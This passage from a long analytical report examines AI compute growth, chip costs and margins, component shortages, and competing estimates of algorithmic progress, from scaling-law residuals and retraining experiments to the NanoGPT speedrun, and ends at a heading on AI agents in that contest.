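In 2024 buyers mostly bought more of the same chips, while in 2025 better chips contributed more than higher spending did. Sales by several smaller chipmakers are missing for 2023, which makes spending growth in 2024 look slightly too high. The two-year figure is a better guide than either year alone, because Blackwell chips arrived almost entirely in 2025. In a survey of leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that performance grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while hardware costs doubled. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth over that longer period, a somewhat larger share than in the two-year figure.

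Spending has kept rising in 2026. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that such spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that making computing power grow faster would now require dramatic changes in the economy.

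### An implied learning rate

The trend rates for price-performance and chip sales gave an apparent learning rate of 26 percent, on the assumption that cumulative production grows as fast as quarterly sales. The actual totals allow a more careful calculation. Adding Epoch AI's sales estimates for 2022 to the later ones gives cumulative production equal to about 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2023 and 22 million by the end of 2025. That is an increase of 13.9 times, or 3.8 doublings. Between the last quarters of those two years, price-performance rose 2.6 times. The learning-curve exponent is then

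w = ln 2.6 / ln 13.9 = 0.36

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.36), or 22 percent. Chips sold before 2022 are missing from the total, and including them would raise the rate slightly.

The 22 percent learning rate is close to the 20 percent that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, but the similarity doesn't prove that production experience lowered the price. The same calculation gives 16 percent for 2024 alone and 29 percent for 2025 alone. In the preceding period, between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, recorded cumulative production grew about eightfold, or three doublings. A 22 percent learning rate would have cut the price of performance by more than half, but it fell by about 6 percent. Missing records of older chips exaggerate the growth in production, though probably not by enough to explain the difference. The price then dropped when Nvidia introduced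 a new design, which suggests that research did more than production experience to lower it.

The demand that followed ChatGPT raised chip production for reasons unrelated to chip costs, somewhat like the wartime orders that economists have used to isolate the effect of experience on costs. Chip prices hardly changed, but manufacturers may still have learned a good deal in those months, because production costs can fall without prices falling.

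### What lies between cost and price

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the production cost of one Blackwell chip with its reported selling price of $30,000 to $40,000. High-bandwidth memory, fast memory chips stacked beside the processor, costs about $2,900. Advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit, costs $1,100, and failures during packaging add about $1,000. The processor itself costs $900. The gross margin on the chip is around 80 percent, but Nvidia's company-wide margin is closer to 73 percent. This is partly because Nvidia sells many chips inside servers with less profitable parts. These margins must cover research and software, which the production cost excludes.

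Learning in packaging can raise the profit margin on a chip without lowering its price. When packaging fails, the maker loses the processor and the memory, which together cost $3,800. Epoch AI estimates that between 65 and 95 percent of packages succeed and notes that Blackwell's yields were low at first but have since improved. Going from the bottom of that range to the top would save about $1,850 per chip, or roughly a quarter of the production cost. That saving is about 5 percent of a $35,000 price, and Nvidia could keep all of it, in which case a learning curve fitted to prices would not show the improvement.

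The cost of using a chip depends on its price and its utilisation, the share of time it spends working. An H100 bought for $26,000 and kept for four years costs $0.74 an hour if it runs all the time, but $1.48 per working hour if it is idle half the time. These figures exclude electricity, servers and buildings. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, lists the H100 at $2.00 an hour in 2026 and the H200 at $2.60. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed but more and faster memory, so customers pay 30 percent more for an improvement that operations per dollar doesn't measure. One company's list prices don't show whether rents have been rising or falling.

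### Shortages and the speed of expansion

Economic theory suggests that a sudden rise in orders should raise prices while capacity is fixed and lower them later, once suppliers have expanded. The scarce inputs for AI chips are memory and packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its most advanced processor production. These companies could have outbid phone and computer makers for more processors, but there was hardly any memory or packaging left to buy.

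The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI found that packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory rose from 52 to 63 percent. Memory's share rose partly because newer chips contain more of it. A B200 has 2.4 times as much memory as an H100.

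Component prices rose in 2026. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned capital spending to higher component prices, and that Meta raised its planned spending range by $10 billion for the same reason. In October, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) still described high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck in production. So the short-run half of the theory holds for components. It is less clear whether the shortage also raised what users pay for computing, although Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, which would tend to raise rental prices.

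Waiting for electricity and buildings also delays the use of new chips. The AI chips sold by January 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as the chips inside it. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. If chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, they will grow more than sixfold during construction. If a developer builds too little, some of its chips will sit idle without power, which raises the cost of each useful operation even if the chips' purchase price has fallen.

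The effect of higher memory prices on chip prices depends on the seller's margin. If memory prices rose by 50 percent, a B200 would cost about $1,450 more to make. If the seller passed on the full increase, a $35,000 price would rise by 4 percent, which would offset little more than a month of price-performance improvement at the recent rate. Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to production cost, so memory makes up a much larger share of what they pay. With memory at 63 percent of component costs, the same rise could increase what they pay by up to 30 percent and offset about eight months of improvement.

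## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published models

Algorithms don't have unit prices and sales figures as chips do, so researchers infer algorithmic efficiency as a residual, the part of the improvement in capability that growth in compute does not explain. Economists infer productivity growth in the same way, as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds 4 points to a capability score, and a new model with four times the compute of an old one scores 12 points more. The extra compute explains 8 of those points. The remaining 4 equal the gain from one more doubling of compute, so algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

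A residual contains everything the analyst left out or measured badly. For AI models, this includes better training data, tuning to well-known tests, and errors in the compute estimates. The residual also depends on how much doubling compute improves performance, which is hard to establish.

### Early estimates from image recognition

The first estimates came from programs that classify photographs. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 popular models and measured how much compute they needed to match AlexNet, a leading model from 2012. The compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. But the estimated rate depends heavily on the performance target. An old model can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little, but it may never reach a hard target, however much compute it uses. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress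 in computer vision*, calculated that the choice of target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by about a factor of ten.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They estimated that compute needs halved every 9 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit for improvement among algorithms, compute and data. The method switches an old model's date, data and compute to those of a newer one, one at a time, and records the improvement at each step. The result depends on the order of the switches, so the method averages over all orders. Between AlexNet and a much larger later model, ViT-H/14, algorithms and compute each accounted for about 44 percent of the improvement and additional data for 12 percent.

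### The augmented scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with N parameters and D training tokens, and let both of its terms shrink over time:

L = E + (A / N^α)e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β)e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. With parameters N and data D fixed, loss falls each year at a speed set by a and b. A model published a year later performs as if it had e^(a/α) times the parameters and e^(b/β) times the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms alone increase effective compute at the rate a/α + b/β. If this sum is 0.99 a year, effective compute doubles every 8.4 months.

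Ho and colleagues used about 200 papers and some new tests to collect data on 231 models, each with a known size, amount of training data, date and loss on one of three standard collections of text. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the rest. The version they chose explained about 91 percent of the variation in the left-out results. It omits E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data.

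"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, algorithmic efficiency improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so on a log scale it accounts for 58 percent of the growth in effective compute. A Shapley value analysis attributes more of the improvement in performance to compute, between 60 and 95 percent. The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, provided a gain equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute, or nearly two years of average algorithmic progress.

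No pair of models in the data shows a gain close to 22,000 times, so that figure is an extrapolation. The uncertainty has also grown since publication. In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the study, gives an estimate recalculated with newer data, with a central value of 3 times a year and an interval of 1.5 to 64.

### Why the split is hard to identify

Developers have increased compute and improved their algorithms at the same time. In the invented example below, each year's best model uses four times as much compute as the previous year's and scores 12 points higher. Each sum starts with the original score, then adds the points from compute and those from algorithms.

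| Year | Compute | Score | If a doubling of compute adds 4 points | If a doubling of compute adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 + 0 + 0 | 100 + 0 + 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 112 | 100 + 8 + 4 | 100 + 4 + 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 124 | 100 + 16 + 8 | 100 + 8 + 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 136 | 100 + 24 + 12 | 100 + 12 + 24 |

Both splits fit every score exactly. In the first, algorithms add 4 points a year, as much as one doubling of compute, so efficiency grows 2 times a year. In the second, they add 8 points a year, as much as four doublings at 2 points each, so efficiency grows 16 times a year. Over three years, the estimated efficiency gains are 8 times and 4,096 times. Learning curves have the same ambiguity when cumulative production grows steadily.

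A model away from the trend can show which split is right. For a model trained in year 3 with only 4 units of compute, the first split predicts a score of 120 and the second predicts 128. Real datasets contain many such models, which makes a fit possible. But developers choose how much compute and data to use, and that choice may depend on how good their algorithms are.

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) explained that if developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let developers use less data, the fit overestimates it. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality produced an estimate of 16.5 percent, and a correlation of −0.5 produced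 93 percent.

Some evidence suggests that the error in the 2024 study is large. Its exponent for data, β, is about 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give about 0.37. Since the rate of progress is b/β, a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole estimate by this factor would reduce the gain from 2.7 times a year to about 12 percent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure because the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Anson Ho later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

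### Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating the value of compute separately. Their paper on the index models capability as

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They first estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They then used k to calculate b for other models and measured how fast it rose at the frontier. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year.

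Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The estimate depends strongly on which family supplies k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 2.7 times |

A lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to algorithms, as in the invented example. Pooling all the models provides far more data but brings back the original problem, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 gained so little from extra compute. Across the three families, the uncertainty range for algorithmic progress is 1 to 50 times a year.

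A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gave the highest estimate, 20 times a year. The estimates range from 2.7 to 20 on a single dataset, so the spread mostly reflects different assumptions about the value of compute.

### The cost of repeating an old result

Frontier progress and catch-up progress are easy to confuse. Frontier progress means how much compute the old methods would need to match today's best model. Estimating this requires extrapolation, because nobody has trained a model with the old methods at that scale. Catch-up progress means how little compute a developer needs today to repeat an earlier result, which researchers can observe directly.

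Catch-up can be much faster, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. It reduces the compute needed to reproduce an old result, but does not similarly reduce the compute needed to achieve a new one.

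A widely discussed catch-up estimate covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of twelve levels on an index of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least training compute. The median across levels is a 16-fold fall in required compute each year, the weighted average is about 60-fold, and individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

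Critics objected that the result depends on inefficient large models. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely seen as having used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so any efficient model that matches them looks like a breakthrough. One level starts with Grok 3, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute, by available estimates. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. However, removing Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 leaves the median at 16 and lowers the weighted average only from 57 to 44. The critic who raised the point accepted this but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so much.

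Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with one-eleventh of the training compute. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, and it generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the same tests. Some of the compute saved in training was therefore used for inference instead, which matters when interpreting the falling prices of running models.

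The catch-up method also has a selection effect, because it records only the most efficient model at each level. The record can therefore improve simply because more developers are trying. The effect could be large, since efficiency varies a great deal even among one company's models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after accounting for developer and release date.

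### Frontier and catch-up in the same data

Mertens and colleagues used 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to study both kinds of progress. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its compute, release period and developer. They expressed scores as log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the share of correct answers after allowing for guessing. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds, and release in the last period instead of the first added 0.69. Shared progress in algorithms therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so this is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 per year.

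More training compute was the main source of improvement at the frontier. The best score rose from 30 percent for Llama 2 70B to 85 percent for GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, which by itself predicts a gain of 2.9. Shared progress and the developer's own methods add another 1.0 to the predicted gain, but GPT-4.5 scored lower than these factors predict. The compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The 50-fold figure is based on Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a cut-down version of a larger model, so it probably leaves out most of the compute used to produce that model.

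The finding about the frontier depends on assuming that compute has the same effect in models of every size. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47, while the last period added 0.80. Those coefficients imply a gain of about 51 times over the same 19 months, or 11 times a year, and reduce the contribution of compute at the frontier from 2.9 to 1.7. For the 61 smaller models, the implied gain is only 1.7 times. The subsamples are small and the estimates imprecise, but they cast doubt on the claim that compute explains nearly all frontier progress. The compute figures for large proprietary models are also third-party estimates, although scaling remained the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues excluded those models.

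### How far apart the estimates are

The table converts the main estimates to annual factors. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others reflect a choice of sample or a personal judgement.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3, as first published |
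| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022 to 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.4 to 11, by sample |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Catch-up estimate | Repeating old results, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 30,000, by level |
| Epoch AI's review | All training, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year is higher than most of the statistical estimates, partly because it includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. The statistical estimates capture post-training poorly because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a general knowledge test. This simple comparison implies slower progress, of 2 to 5 times a year.

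A rate of 10 times a year also needs an explanation. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier. The two designs differ, but not obviously enough to account for a gain of that size. Ho suggests that many efficiency gains grow with the compute used, as the retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) indicate, and that much of the rest comes from better data.

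### Data as a source of progress

The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge argues from experience and offers no measurement, but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

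*pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small experiment that combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with public datasets from the same years. It compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and better model recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the sum of these gains. Using the newest recipe and data together helped as much as 1.57 times the compute per year, or about 15 times over the six years. The 15-fold gain is well below the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied, so they may overlap, or the measurements may be too noisy to tell.

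The experiment's largest runs used about 30,000 times less compute than GPT-3. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and scientific papers, scored worse than those trained on the older web-based dataset, probably because little of the Pile's content helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. Model research also has benefits that the experiment could not detect, such as keeping very large training runs stable.

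Better data also explains some estimates less well than others. The 2024 study measured loss on fixed collections of text, where exam-style training data should help less than it does on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found larger gains in the use of data than of parameters, which fits Millidge's argument, but their method cannot separate better data from better ways of learning from it. Anson Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the split between data and parameter gains.

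If data is responsible for much of the gain, part of the residual is an input that developers buy. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. Including this spending in the accounting would reduce the share of the gain attributed to discovery, and forecasters would have to consider whether developers can keep increasing their spending.

The supply of good data may also run short. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from the same public archive of web pages, and repeatedly filtering a fixed collection eventually brings smaller gains. Synthetic data might extend the supply, but the experiment did not test it. Data bought for particular skills also complicates the residual, because a set of mathematics problems may greatly reduce the compute needed for a mathematics score and do almost nothing for other work. Mertens and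 colleagues found some sign of such differences. Shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute on a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5 times on MMLU-Pro.

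## Retraining experiments and speed contests

Published models differ in many ways at once, so residual estimates cannot show which change caused which gain. In a controlled experiment, researchers can measure the effect of one improvement by training the same model with and without it, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the compute each version needs to reach the same loss. This takes many training runs, so the models have to be small. Outsiders can also test only the methods that developers have published.

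### Removing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used such experiments to reconstruct progress in language models from 2012 to 2023. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a fifty-thousandth the size of GPT-3. They replaced one component at a time with an older version, retuned the size of the training steps, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

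Most of the reductions in compute were small. Transformers include a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network, and moving this step from after each layer to before it reduced compute needs by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word order, 1.17 for a newer activation function (the curve that each artificial neuron applies to its input), and less than 1.05 for newer schedules for the size of the training steps. The papers that first proposed such improvements generally reported larger gains than later comparisons found.

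The gains also didn't multiply when components were combined. Based on the separate results, four of the newer components together should save a factor of 3.43, but the measured saving was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved. Multiplying separately measured improvements is likewise likely to overestimate progress.

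At this scale, even switching from an LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the modern Transformer cut the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of only 6.28. LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed summary of what came before, were the leading language models until the Transformer arrived in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues added other studies' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves, but could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

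### How a gain grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and fitted a scaling law to each. With T as training compute, the fitted curves are

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × T^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × T^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid. Ten times the compute lowers the rest of the loss by 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM. To keep up with a tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, the LSTM's compute must increase about 24-fold, because 10^(0.093/0.067) is about 24. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in its compute. The table lists this advantage, calculated from the two curves.

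| Compute used by the Transformer | Compute an LSTM needs for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90 times |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | 540 times |
| 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 times |

The Transformer is the same design in every row, but its benefit grows with the compute used, which makes it a scale-dependent improvement. Effective compute assumes instead that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Among the trained models, the Transformer's advantage rose from 6.28 times at a loss of 5.3 to 26 times at a loss of 4.4. The largest Transformer took only about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, so the lower rows are extrapolations.

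The improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly change its exponent, which is −0.089 for a version with the older components. But on the fitted curves, even that small difference roughly doubles the newer version's advantage when compute increases a millionfold.

A second scale-dependent improvement came from dividing compute between parameters and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, instead of following the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measured it. They assumed that Hoffmann's loss formula was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following the earlier advice. The calculated gain is 2.6 times at 10¹⁶ operations, 1.2 times at 10²⁰, where the two recommendations nearly agree, and about 9 times at 2 × 10²³.

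### From small experiments to yearly rates

To reconstruct the historical record, Gundlach and colleagues combined these results with a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They then applied the combined gain to the compute that notable models used each year. In one version, algorithmic efficiency improves 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.23 per year, and the two scale-dependent improvements account for 89 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. In another, efficiency improves 3,360-fold, or by a factor of 2.1 per year, and the same two improvements account for 88 percent.

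For a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations, the gain is only about 155-fold, or 1.58 times a year when spread over 2012 to 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) spreads the same gain over 2017 to 2025 to get 1.9 times a year. The choice of dates matters when one invention provides most of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the evidence as gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier.

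The frontier rate can show steady progress even when developers discover nothing new. If they kept training the same Transformer with 4.2 times more compute each year, its efficiency would rise by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to another Transformer. An estimate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on which old algorithm it uses for comparison, and rapid progress relative to a 2012 method is weak evidence of how fast today's methods are improving.

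The total is also very sensitive to the difference between the exponents. Making that difference 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, changes the 3,360-fold gain to between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Those totals correspond to yearly gains of 1.8 and 2.6 times, so the yearly rate is less uncertain than the total.

The LSTM may also be poorly tuned, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard setting that randomly disables parts of the network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Undiscovered settings might narrow the gap further or make it grow more slowly. However, the trend for notable models puts compute in 2025 at 2 × 10²³ operations, less than GPT-3 used in 2020. If the curves hold at larger scales,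 the gain for the leading models is much bigger than the reconstruction implies.

Mixture-of-experts models may also belong among the scale-dependent improvements. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. Either estimate would raise the scale-dependent share of past progress.

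### Would progress continue without more compute?

Cunningham and colleagues use two simple models to show why scale dependence matters for forecasts. C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The standard model is

C = A × T

In this model, doubling the quality of the algorithms always doubles capability. Their alternative is a deliberately extreme case of scale dependence:

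C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, the developer lacks the compute to use further algorithmic improvements, so capability stays at T² until compute grows. The table compares the two models, with A and T both starting at 10.

| Change | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Better algorithms only | 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
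| More compute only | 10 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |

In the second model, algorithms discovered too early are not wasted. A developer that already has A = 20 quadruples its capability when it doubles its compute. The two models give identical results if A has never exceeded T, so a history in which A and T grew together is not evidence for either model over the other. The retraining experiments suggest that the truth is between the two models, because the Transformer beats the LSTM even at small scale, but by much less than at large scale.

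If the second model were roughly right, a halt in compute growth would eventually halt algorithmic progress too. Cunningham and colleagues reply that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects ten times more compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best with little compute, and researchers can't check that a method works at a scale they can't afford. If compute were limited for the long term, developers might look for different algorithms and find them, as university laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent.

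Forethought argues that scale dependence could shift forecasts in either direction. Past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline estimates, which suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But each level of compute may make a different set of algorithms useful, so the number of ideas available at today's scale could be much larger or smaller than at earlier scales. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at a large enough scale, whereas at a small scale a researcher might mistake the Transformer's advantage for better tuning.

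A count of past innovations gives some support to the reply. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that half of the innovations it catalogues would have been possible even if developers had been limited to eight H100 chips or to the compute used to train GPT-2. But the count is based on the compute needed to develop an innovation, which can be far less than the compute at which it becomes useful, and it weights minor and major innovations equally.

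All these experiments concern pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training may behave differently. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, only works if the model already succeeds some of the time. Forethought thinks it therefore probably benefits from scale, but no study has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Their reconstruction excludes that gain and any methods that companies have kept secret.

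### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that shows how much people can speed up training at a fixed scale. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. The fastest training time wins, and each record-holder publishes the full code for others to build on. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

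This works out to a more than sixfold speedup per year, but the rate is that high mostly because the contest began with an old recipe. METR classified each record by the origin of its main idea. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. From January 2025 to April 2026, when most contributions were original, training time fell by 57 percent, which means speed about doubled each year.

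The early records included one invention, a new optimiser called Muon (an optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Developers later used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other records came from changing the network's structure, splitting the work among the chips more efficiently, or speeding up individual calculations. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* roughly estimates the time saved by each of a series of changes in 2025. The estimates add up to 19 seconds from changes to the model and its training method and 9 seconds from software engineering.

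*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by Gundlach, estimates that nearly all of the speedup since 2024 came from doing fewer operations. Measured from GPT-2's release in 2019, the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, almost the same as the 1.58 found in the retraining experiments at a similar scale. The match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, the speedrun implies a 6.8-fold gain and the retraining experiments only 2.9-fold. The experiments may have missed some improvements, and some speedrun gains may come from tricks that work only for this task.

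The 700-fold cut in GPT-2's training time also includes gains from running each operation faster on the same hardware. METR compares Whitfill's 700-fold estimate with Gundlach's estimate of a 75-fold fall in cost. In both, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, but the totals differ by almost a factor of ten.

The contest provides little evidence that the gains depend on scale. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, with slightly larger gains for the small model. But both sizes are tiny by current standards, and contestants choose ideas because they work on the small model. The rules also fix the training data, so the contest cannot measure progress from better data.

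### What one percent costs

Because contributors can say how long they worked, the speedrun also allows an estimate of the cost of each gain, which is rare in research on algorithms. In July 2026, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records took 142 hours and together cut training time by 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours for each 1 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised the estimates by 58 percent because the model had underestimated the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 percent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Halving the training time takes about 69 successive cuts of 1 percent, so it would cost around $170,000.

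METR calls the estimate highly uncertain. The AI model's guesses matched the contributors' reports poorly. One contributor remembered a change taking 40 hours, mostly for reading and experiments, while the model's guess was about 7 hours. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose ideas the contestants borrowed, as well as time spent thinking between records. One of the two contributors put this thinking time at about 500 hours over 18 records, or 28 hours per record. The six records in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so including the thinking time would roughly double the cost.

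The cost of each 1 percent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. This is surprising, because contestants should use the easiest ideas first, and METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a wider range. Early records were far cheaper, at around $200 for each 1 percent, because contestants were mostly applying other people's research.

### AI agents in the contest

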